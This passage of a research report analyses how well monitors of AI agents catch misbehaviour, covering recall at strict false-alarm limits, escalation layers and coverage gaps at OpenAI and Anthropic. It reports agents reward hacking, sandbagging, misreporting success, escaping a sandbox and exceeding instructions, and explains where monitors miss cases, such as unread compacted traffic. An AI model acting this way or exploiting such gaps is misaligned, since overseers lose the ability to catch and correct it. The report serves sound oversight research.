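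A full queue can also hide a trend. If most of the 15 reviewed transcripts are already real cases, the number confirmed can hardly rise even when the behaviour becomes twice as common, and a CUSUM of confirmed cases will stay flat. The weighted random sample does not have this ceiling, but it is too small to show a change quickly. The company should log the lowest score that reviewers reach each week and measure recall on constructed cases at that score. If the lowest score keeps rising, the company needs more reviewers or a better second-stage monitor.

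## Experiments on labelled AI transcripts

Researchers usually test monitors on transcripts that people or programs have labelled. Most of these experiments fix a false positive rate of 5% or 10% and measure recall, which is a fair way to compare monitors and find faults in a design. But a 5% rate is 2,000 times the 0.0025% that the example company's review budget allows, and recall at 0.0025% would be lower, possibly much lower.

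### Language models as auditors

METR's MALT data set contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR tested language models as monitors, each of which read a transcript in chunks and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the test with a nearly unchanged prompt and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). At the same false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A November 2026 OpenTools news report, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, appears to describe this study. It lists detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for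 sandbagging.

Newer models do not explain the improvement, because GPT-5 was also one of METR's monitors, and none of those had caught more than 87%. MALT has only 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, so a gap of 11 percentage points is about 11 cases. A different selection of transcripts could account for much of the gap.

The sandbagging figures are weaker evidence. METR found no severe sandbagging that arose naturally, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. The sabotage is often obvious because the agent writes out its plan to make a deliberate mistake. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors caught less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. An agent that sandbagged without writing down its plan would be harder to catch than these figures suggest.

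A monitor can miss reward hacking even when it is plain in the code. One agent replaced the clock that timed its program, so that the program seemed 1,000 times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Refusals can also leave results missing. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined to label any of the logs, and Hall and Thompson left both models out instead of changing the prompt. A company would need a second monitor for transcripts that the first one refuses to label.

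Real investigations can also involve far longer transcripts. Hall and Thompson describe METR's inquiry into a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, about $300 per transcript, and found that one of its analysis models often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

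### Precision at realistic base rates

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate has that precision when about 3.3% of transcripts contain the behaviour. With the same monitor, rarer behaviours give:

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per 2,000 catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.3% | 40% | 3,000 |
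| 2% | 29% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 17% | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 102,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1,020,000 |

Some misbehaviour is common enough for the upper rows to apply. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. At that rate, there would be one real case for every three to four flags. A week of a million transcripts would also contain about 20,000 cases of each behaviour, so the company's difficulty would be choosing which ones to read. The bottom row is a better guide for unauthorised deletion of customer data.

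Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are unsuited to tasks that require catching nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. To make such estimates, the company would have to correct for false flags, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the true rate of the behaviour were 2% and the company believed this monitor's false positive rate was 4% when it was actually 5%, the estimate would rise to 3.0%. A false positive rate measured on 1,000 clean transcripts could easily be off by one percentage point.

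MALT is also too small to show that a monitor would work at low base rates. It contains 1,014 transcripts that people reviewed and found benign. If a monitor flagged none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, its precision for a behaviour present in 1 transcript in 10,000 would be only about 3%, even with 98% recall.

### A cheap gate before the auditor

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested an escalation ladder on OpenAgentSafety, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. The auditor labelled actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and a run counted as detected after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. In the gated versions, a set of rules determined when to call the auditor.

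| Set-up | Recall | False positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate halved the false positive rate and used less than a third of the tokens, but it lowered recall by about nine percentage points. A language model had tuned both the gate's rules and the auditor's prompt, so the gate alone may not explain all of the improvement. The untuned gate missed more than half of the cases the auditor would have caught and saved less than a third of the tokens. A company that copied the tuned rules might get either result on its own traffic, and it would have to test the gate on cases the rules were not written to catch.

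The tuned set-up is still far from usable for rare behaviours. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of about 12, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 800 flags to find one real case.

### Cheating or honest failure

Many clean transcripts show an agent failing at its task, and some of those failures look like cheating. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which agents often cheat and often fail honestly. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent that got the quantities wrong could also mark every order complete and get the same inflated score.

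A program labelled each run by replaying it, undoing the suspected manipulation and checking whether the score fell, so the labels did not depend on anyone's impression of the agent's motives. The replay shows what the agent did, but it can't separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Of 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, 14 contained attempts to cheat and 35 were honest failures.

Kezendirane gave several monitors the full log and a summary of how each action had changed the order list. One prompt named the two forbidden actions, and another defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The study used a cut-off of 0.5 on the monitor's suspicion score rather than fixing the false positive rate, and aimed to flag at most 20% of honest failures.

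| Monitor and prompt | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B, effect on score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect on score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewriting the small monitor's prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The more capable model distinguished cheating from failure better, but the sample was small. It flagged 1 of 35 failures, which gives a 95% interval of 1% to 15% for its false positive rate. The fixed rules did best partly because they used the same definitions of cheating as the labels.

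Giving the monitors a summary of changes did not reliably help. With the summary, the small monitor flagged 20 honest failures under the named-actions prompt, up from 10 without it, and Gemini caught 6 attempts to cheat, down from 10. A monitor may misread information that a person would find decisive, so a company that gives its monitors more context should measure the effect.

The most worrying result involved cheating that neither the prompts nor the rules mentioned. In scripted runs, the agent added easy orders from outside the task and completed them to raise its average. Gemini usually described this accurately but flagged none of the first 5 runs and none of 25 new ones, even when its prompt defined manipulation by its effect. Given the full log, the small monitor flagged all 25 new runs and none of 25 similar but honest ones. However, its explanations cited steps the agent never took,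 such as removing required orders. A reviewer who checked those explanations against the log might dismiss all the alarms as false.

Fixed rules are a sensible first defence against known tricks, and a language model can look for others. Rules and Gemini together caught all 14 cheating attempts and also flagged one honest failure. The experiment with unfamiliar cheating suggests that the language model should also describe unusual actions for a person to judge, because it can describe an action accurately but classify it wrongly.

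### Does a sequential test earn its cost?

When a monitor scores every step of an agent's work, the simplest rule raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, first released in December 2025, proposed a rule that learns from the whole series of scores. The scores come from a verifier, a model that rates how well each step is going. At each step, a logistic regression trained on labelled runs uses the scores so far to estimate the chance g that the run will succeed. The method then calculates an approximate likelihood ratio:

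M = (1 − g)/g × s/(1 − s)

where s is the share of all runs that succeed. If half of all runs succeed and the estimate for this one has dropped to 10%, M is 9. If 90% of runs succeed, the same estimate gives an M of 81, because the scores must have been much worse than usual to bring it so low. An alarm sounds when M crosses a threshold, which the method sets from the highest M in each successful calibration run, using the same ranked-score calculation as Tong and colleagues.

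Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six data sets and three agents, using a few hundred labelled runs for calibration. They compared it with the raw verifier score, a recalibrated score and a verifier score with a ranked-score threshold. They report that the method controlled false alarms better and had higher recall overall. It also ended failing runs earlier. On one data set, it kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

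The raw and recalibrated scores have no guarantee on false alarms. A ranked-score threshold on the verifier score has exactly the same guarantee as *E-valuator*. *E-valuator* is therefore worth its extra complexity only if it catches more failures or catches them sooner.

Schirmer and colleagues tested *E-valuator* directly and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their first experiment monitored step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. Every method received the same verifier scores and calibration data, with false alarm targets from 5% upwards. A single high-confidence threshold caught about as many wrong answers as the calibrated version of *E-valuator*, and caught them earlier, after about half of the solution.

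Calibrated *E-valuator* had the highest recall on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the simple thresholds had the highest recall on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges. The simple thresholds raised the alarm earlier on both datasets.

One version of *E-valuator* exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Instead of calibrating the threshold, it uses 1/α, or 20 for a 5% target. That threshold is valid for an exact e-process, but the estimated ratio M is only an approximation. This version also had the highest recall at strict targets, but a monitor that exceeds its false alarm limit tends to catch more.

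The two groups disagree about speed as well as recall. Sadhuka and colleagues found that their method ended failing runs sooner than a ranked-score threshold did, while Schirmer and colleagues found it slower. Part of the difference may arise because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over detected failures, which favours a method that misses the difficult ones. But this cannot easily explain the mathematics result, where calibrated *E-valuator* and the high-confidence threshold caught similar numbers of failures.

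For rare misconduct, the simple threshold is the better default because it needs only clean transcripts. *E-valuator* also needs examples of bad runs to model what they look like at every step, and a company that confirms four cases of a behaviour a week has few. *E-valuator*'s sequential method could be worthwhile for common failures with hundreds of labelled examples, such as coding agents getting stuck.

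The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which is very easy to collect, recall at a 30% false alarm target fell from over 90% to around 50%, with large losses for all four methods. A company that can fund only one improvement should probably choose a better monitor.

### Probes at strict alarm limits

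Activation probes also look better in overall ranking scores than at the thresholds a company would use. Gao tested them in four settings and found benefits in two, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model would refuse. Monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms, they caught 64.2% of high-stakes requests and 71.9% of refusals, and at 10% they caught 74.2% and 78.2%. Gao reports that activations substantially improved detection at low false alarm rates in both settings.

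The third setting, AgentDojo, tests prompt injection, in which an agent reads data containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Each case was ten attempts at the same task by a Qwen2.5 7B agent. The probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. Its AUROC compared individual attempts, but the threshold had to be high enough that safe attempts rarely raised an alarm anywhere in a case.

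Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases in advance and labelled the test insufficient because it had only 38. The shortfall hardly affects the conclusion. With no catches in 38 independent cases, the 95% upper limit on recall is 7.6%, and two more misses would have lowered it only to 7.2%.

The AgentDojo monitors that exceeded their 10% limit reached 18.7% with activations alone and 20.0% with activations and text. In the fourth setting, agents operated business software through a web browser. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but this setting had only 23 independent clean cases, too few to support a threshold.

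Small calibration sets and changed test conditions would also harm other monitors, so these failures do not show that probes are useless for agents. But AUROC was a poor predictor of the failures. In one exploratory comparison on refusals, Gao found a change that lowered AUROC while improving results at the 10% limit.

Gao also proves that if a transcript includes all the text a model has read, an ideal reader of the transcript could do at least as well as any probe, because the model computes its activations from that text. A probe may still help because real readers are not ideal, and it may find the relevant information with less computation. But an improvement from adding a probe is not evidence that it has found a hidden intention absent from the text.

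### Alarms before the failure

A monitor that stops an agent must raise its alarm before the harm occurs. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model begins repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. The team generated 36,300 responses from each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A few percent of the responses ended in loops. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked every test-set response that had reached the limit.

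The researchers trained activation probes to respond up to 256 tokens before a loop and set the thresholds so that 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm. On Apertus and Llama, the first alarm came before the loop in more than half of the detected cases, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens, or roughly one or two paragraphs. That is enough time for software to stop the model, but not for a person to intervene. On Mistral, most first alarms came after the loop had started.

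Some early alarms are due to chance, because an alarm at a random point in a response will often precede a loop that starts late. De Negri and colleagues therefore compared the probes with random alarms calibrated to the same 5% limit. The probes warned early more often than the random alarms on all three models. None of the six simpler methods, which used signs such as repeated phrases or the model's confidence, did much better than the random alarms.

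AUROC barely reflected these differences. A rule that flagged any response at the length limit had a nearly perfect AUROC, although it could never give advance warning. Probes trained on different layers of Apertus all had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the probe at the worst layer.

The start of repetition is much easier to identify than the start of deception, which may have no single first token. For an unauthorised action, the relevant moment is when the agent issues the command, which is usually clear from the log. A company could use the same approach to measure what share of alarms arrive before the command.

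### Several behaviours at once

None of these experiments sets thresholds for several behaviours jointly. METR tests reward hacking and sandbagging separately, and its main results compare transcripts containing the target behaviour with entirely benign ones. In live traffic, a monitor for sandbagging also receives transcripts that contain reward hacking, and may flag them as sandbagging by mistake. Schirmer and colleagues leave combining several signals to future work, and Gao notes that a guarantee for one threshold needs a further correction to cover several groups of tasks at once. The closest experiment is in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, which set separate thresholds for different parts of an agent's tool call.

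The published figures do not show what share of clean transcripts a full set of monitors would flag. With 20 monitors at a 5% false positive rate, the share could be from 5% to 100%, depending on how much their false positives overlap. A researcher could measure it without new labels by running every monitor on MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts and counting those that at least one monitor flags. This would give the combined rate to within about three percentage points.

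The company could also use the same scores to set a single joint threshold for all the monitors. It would first convert each monitor's score into its rank among one set of clean transcripts, to make the monitors comparable. It would then take the most extreme rank for each transcript in a second clean set and calibrate the threshold on those ranks. This limits the share of clean transcripts that raise any alarm, however strongly the monitors are correlated, just as taking the highest score in a transcript accounts for correlated steps.

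Misbehaviour is also far more common in most of these data sets than in the invented week. It appears in 62% of the transcripts that METR's reviewers checked and in 23% of Kezendirane's 60 runs. In the mathematics experiment, 10% of Claude Haiku's answers and 74% of Mistral's were wrong. These high rates leave too few clean transcripts to test strict thresholds, though they do not in themselves distort recall or the false positive rate.

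The strictest false-alarm limit in any of these experiments was 1%, for the probes that warn of repetition, which is 400 times the 0.0025% the company can tolerate. In Gao's two successful settings, halving the limit from 10% to 5% lowered recall by 10 and 6 percentage points. Reaching 0.0025% would take about 11 more halvings. These results are not enough to determine recall at that limit. Measuring it would take more than 100,000 clean transcripts, a number that AI companies collect every week.

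## Reports from monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies run their monitors on millions of real transcripts a week, so they could measure things that can't be measured with small labelled data sets, such as recall at a very strict threshold. Nearly all the public figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about its offline monitoring.

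### About 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of transcripts

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on the monitoring of coding agents that its staff used. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything that an agent saw, wrote and did. Across tens of millions of transcripts, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

Turning a number of alerts into a number of cases requires precision and recall:

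cases = alerts × precision / recall

Suppose there were 20 million transcripts, so that 1 in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. The same 1,000 alerts are then consistent with very different base rates:

| Precision | Recall | Cases | Base rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 80% | 1,125 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 625 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 5,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

The phrase "tens of millions" adds further uncertainty, since 1,000 alerts would be 1 in 10,000 transcripts if there were 10 million, but 1 in 90,000 if there were 90 million. The alert total also combines different behaviours, so it doesn't give the base rate of any one of them.

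By the rule of three, seeing no highest-severity alerts is consistent with up to about 4 highest-severity cases if the monitor's recall is 80%, and up to 30 if it is 10%. These limits hold only if the monitor graded severity correctly. Any highest-severity case it rated as moderate would be among the 1,000 moderate ones, so people would have to read all of those before concluding that there were no highest-severity cases.

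Outside evidence suggests some misbehaviour is much more common. Zhang found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success at a rate of 2% each, which would mean 400,000 cases of each in 20 million transcripts. OpenAI's agents may behave better, or its moderate level may be stricter than Zhang's definition of severe, which includes falsely claiming a reviewer's approval. Low recall could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI could find out by applying Zhang's definitions to a random sample of its own transcripts. At a 2% rate, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 cases of each behaviour.

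Very rare incidents can also share a cause. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its search of 481 million transcripts came from tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web. Dividing four by 481 million therefore underestimates the risk in tests with the same fault and probably overestimates it in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's layers

By October 2026, OpenAI had a system with four automated layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from 0 to 3:

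- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes.
- **Layer 1** is a model-based reviewer, a language model that judges the activity.
- **Layer 2** is an investigative agent.
- **Layer 3** is an automated investigation.

People then decide on the response. OpenAI's stated aim is for them to intervene before an incident escalates.

Recall falls with each layer, as in any escalation ladder. If each of the four layers passes on 95% of the real cases that reach it, 81% of all real cases reach a person, and that share drops to 66% if each layer passes on 90%. An investigating agent can in principle open files and logs that the earlier layers did not read, which would make it less likely to repeat their mistakes.

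The system also passes on a random 5% of unflagged activity. This catches a few extra cases, but it is more useful for measuring what the earlier check missed. Suppose the company in the example samples 5% of the 989,921 transcripts that one of its monitors clears each week, 20 of which contain the behaviour. The sample has about 49,500 transcripts and, on average, one of those 20 cases. If later layers identify every sampled case, the company will find about 52 in a year. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 1,040 missed cases, with a standard error of about 144. That is precise enough to measure the monitor's 80% recall to within a few percentage points, which the 500 human reviews are far too few to do.

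The estimate depends heavily on the later layers. If the next layer wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, the weekly sample produces about 495 false flags for every real one. Counting every flag as a miss would give an estimate of about 9,900 missed cases a week instead of 20, so only confirmed cases should count. The estimate will be too low if the later layers tend to miss the same cases as the first monitor. If they recognise only a fifth of the cases it missed, the company will estimate 4 misses a week instead of 20 and put the first monitor's recall at 95%.

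### Detection rates on recorded incidents

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses. According to the Japanese news site Gigazine, the system detected 79.6%, 90.3% and 91.4% of recorded incidents at three levels of severity.

Whether these differences are statistically significant depends on the number of incidents. The gap between 79.6% and 90.3% would just reach the 5% significance threshold with about 84 incidents at each level, while the gap between 90.3% and 91.4% would need about 5,300 at each level. Recorded incidents also include only those that a person or system noticed. If a monitor detected many of them, testing a similar monitor on them will overstate its recall.

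OpenAI has also reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flag. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, if half of all cases are obvious, and the monitor catches all of those but only 20% of the rest, its recall is 60%, but measuring it against those employees' flags would give 100%. Even without this bias, ten matches out of ten would show only that recall is at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

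The severity grade given to an action can depend on whether the action happened to fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it, and tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out and did no harm. For measuring recall, it would be better to grade an action by what it would have done if it had worked.

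OpenAI notes that, when rerun, the model did not necessarily repeat the same misaligned action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. A drop in undetected misconduct can therefore come from better behaviour as well as better monitoring. A company needs to score the saved transcripts with the old and new monitors to isolate the monitor's effect, and it needs reruns to see what an agent does after a pause.

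OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can inspect it and continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI could use those decisions to keep a running estimate of the monitor's precision with little extra effort, although users who want their task finished may dismiss some real alarms. OpenAI has not published the share of pauses that were false.

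In the best-known recorded incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

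This is weak evidence of high recall, because a monitor with only 5% recall would succeed in a single trial one time in 20. It is more informative about coverage, because a guardrail that works in production gives no protection in a test where it is switched off. Incidents become less useful for testing once developers have used them to improve a monitor. OpenAI sensibly builds new evaluations from observed failures, but incidents that nobody had seen when the monitor was last changed will give the least biased measure of recall.

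### How much of the traffic monitors read

The best outside figures on coverage come from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, starting on 21 July 2026. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the company's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%.

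Eligible traffic is what the company intends to monitor. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) points out that errors, overload or bugs could keep some of it from reaching a monitor. The monitor returned errors on less than 0.2% of requests. Compaction, in which an agent replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary so that it can keep going, caused a much larger gap. METR estimates that about 10% of eligible Codex traffic went unread between May and July because the monitor did not read these steps. OpenAI's staff had already found the problem, and they fixed it during the visit.

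These figures multiply:

0.992 × 0.90 × 0.998 ≈ 0.89

With 80% recall on the traffic it reads, such a monitor would catch about 71% of all cases if the unread traffic were like the rest. The unread traffic is probably different, because it comes mostly from long sessions, which give an agent more chances to misbehave. Agents condense their memory when they have done a lot of work, and this is why the gap mostly affects those sessions.

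In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its coding traffic was outside its monitoring. METR's later estimate of 10% covers different months and includes traffic that the monitor was supposed to read but didn't, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. A company should publish both the share of traffic it intends to monitor and the share that a monitor actually finished reading. METR's estimate is also very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. The evaluators could not measure the traffic on an internal research service, so they left it out of the 75% to 94% range. At the start of the visit, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error.

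All of this describes OpenAI's system on or before 21 July. The company has since expanded the system and says it has patched every flaw the evaluators found that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not checked those fixes.

Coverage also affects how long it takes to detect misconduct. At the time, the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so if an agent misbehaved early in a two-day task, nobody would have learned of it until the task ended. OpenAI said in March that higher-severity cases go to human review within 30 minutes, but that excludes any time before the monitor runs.

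Even a quick response may come too late. OpenAI told its long-running model to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen the new method, and several of their later records cite it.

### What Anthropic's monitors catch

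Anthropic reportedly reviewed more than 140,000 transcripts and found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the relevant actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

One plausible explanation is that the monitor accepted the innocent account of each action in the agent's reasoning, as METR's analysis model did in the Hugging Face inquiry. But reading the reasoning can also help, as it did with the sandbagging in METR's data set, where the agent often wrote out its plan. The effect probably depends on whether the agent admits to misconduct in its reasoning or justifies it.

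This means tests with constructed attacks can mislead. If the constructed transcripts contain openly malicious reasoning, a monitor that reads it may score very well and still miss nearly all real cases in which the agent believes it is being helpful. A company should measure recall separately for misconduct the agent admits and misconduct it rationalises, giving the monitor exactly the input it receives in live operation.

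Showing the monitor the model's reasoning also affects the flag rate. With 1,000 relevant actions a month, the monitor would flag 10 when shown the reasoning and 500 without it. A company that stopped showing the reasoning would therefore see 50 times as many flags with no change in the model's behaviour. Hiding the reasoning may also increase false flags, so it is not necessarily better overall. Running both versions would catch at least 50% of the actions, at roughly twice the cost.

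Anthropic has published a false positive rate for a different monitoring task, detecting people who misuse its models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

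The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall. If the classifier catches 80% of real misuse, all its flags are correct, and self-assessment catches 78% of the cases it flags, then the recall of self-assessment could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the classifier's misses it catches. It seems to catch some, because Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If the 1% false positive rate was calculated by treating every conversation the classifier cleared as harmless, some of those false positives may be real misuse.

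Even so, a 1% rate would produce far more false flags than people could read, so the priority score is essential.

### What GovAI wants companies to report

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well offline monitoring works from what OpenAI and Anthropic publish. It recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of constructed attack transcripts that the whole process sends to human review;
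3. report the share of those that reviewers then escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the constructed attacks similar to real ones.

Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of the chance that someone acts on an attack. If a company monitors 90% of its outputs, sends 60% of attack transcripts to people, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the estimate is 43%. The fourth figure shows whether they act in time. The fifth recommendation matters most for the second and third figures, which are of little use if the attacks used to measure them are unrealistic.

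The most valuable of these would be the share of attacks that reach a person. Anthropic's monitors flag at most about 0.2% of its transcripts, so their combined false positive rate cannot be much above that. After the second automated stage, at most about one in a million clean transcripts reaches a person. That limit is far stricter than any threshold in the published experiments, and the 0.0025% in the invented example is 25 times as high. Filtering this strict could discard most real cases, and the published share of attacks that monitors flag would not show that loss.

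*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of affected organisations, which Anthropic says is at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. METR agreed in advance to publish only a short account of its visit to OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold the details of an incident or a security flaw, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals, such as how many alerts reviewers judged to be false.

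### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can use evidence that the public doesn't see. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

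They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a problem of low statistical power. Suppose the methods would find nothing alarming 99% of the time if the risk were low and 90% of the time if it were high. Finding nothing alarming is then only 1.1 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high, so it would raise a 50% belief in low risk to about 52%.

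Jurkovic and colleagues came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested after seeing some examples that the company had withheld from the public version. Companies choose which cases to publish, so published cases can make their monitoring look stronger than it is.

METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

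In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The assessors will work on site under a protocol that covers disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If they are allowed to run constructed attacks through the whole system, they could supply the end-to-end figure that GovAI asks for.

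### Tracking many behaviours

OpenAI uses different methods for behaviours it already knows about and those it has yet to discover. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 3 December 2026) describes three methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment.

Fixed tests and open-ended audits should use different statistics. For a fixed set of tests, the company knows the number of metrics in advance and can use the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. An auditor may try hundreds of ideas before finding a problem, so the usual p-value for the idea that found it would be misleading. A single confirmed case still proves that the behaviour can happen. To learn how common it is, the company should define it as a new metric and count it in fresh transcripts.

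The same applies to behaviours that companies discover in use. Anthropic sorted the unintended actions it found into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The cases that led the company to define a category should not also count as evidence that the behaviour is increasing, because they would make the first period look unusually bad.

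OpenAI's account also discusses whether test results carry over to real use, and whether models detect that they are being tested. If a model cheats in 1% of tests but 2% of real tasks because it detects the tests, a rate alarm with a baseline taken from the tests would go off soon after release, even though the model had not changed. The baseline should therefore come from deployment.

### What companies publish

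OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures on coverage, delay and recall in tests. They publish much less about false alarms and how their monitors work together.

| Design quantity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of coding traffic outside monitoring | Sampling rate for some internal traffic |
| Recall on tests | Rates on recorded incidents | Share of constructed attacks that monitors flag |
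| Review delay | Within 30 minutes for higher-severity cases | Dates of some individual incidents |
| False positive rate | Not published | 1% for misuse self-assessment only |
| Alarm thresholds | Not published | Not published |
| Correlation between monitors' errors | Not published | Not published |
| Division of reviews among behaviours | Not published | Only the approximate weekly total |

The missing correlation matters most for OpenAI's layers of monitors. OpenAI staff have said that several monitors, including older models, read each transcript. How much protection the extra monitors add depends on how often they all miss the same cases. OpenAI could use its existing tests to publish the share of recorded incidents missed by both monitors in each pair. If two monitors each miss 10% of incidents and their errors are independent, about 1% of incidents will be missed by both. If the share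 missed by both is close to 10%, the second monitor adds almost nothing.

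## Records from vaccine safety and hospital regulation

AI companies have published almost nothing about how many of their alarms turn out to be real, but researchers in two areas of medicine have published accounts of what happened after theirs. US vaccine safety teams have run sequential tests on rare outcomes since 2005, and a team in London has charted deaths at English hospitals every month since 2007. England's hospital regulator also combined many indicators into one score to decide where to send inspectors, and outside researchers compared the scores with what the inspectors found.

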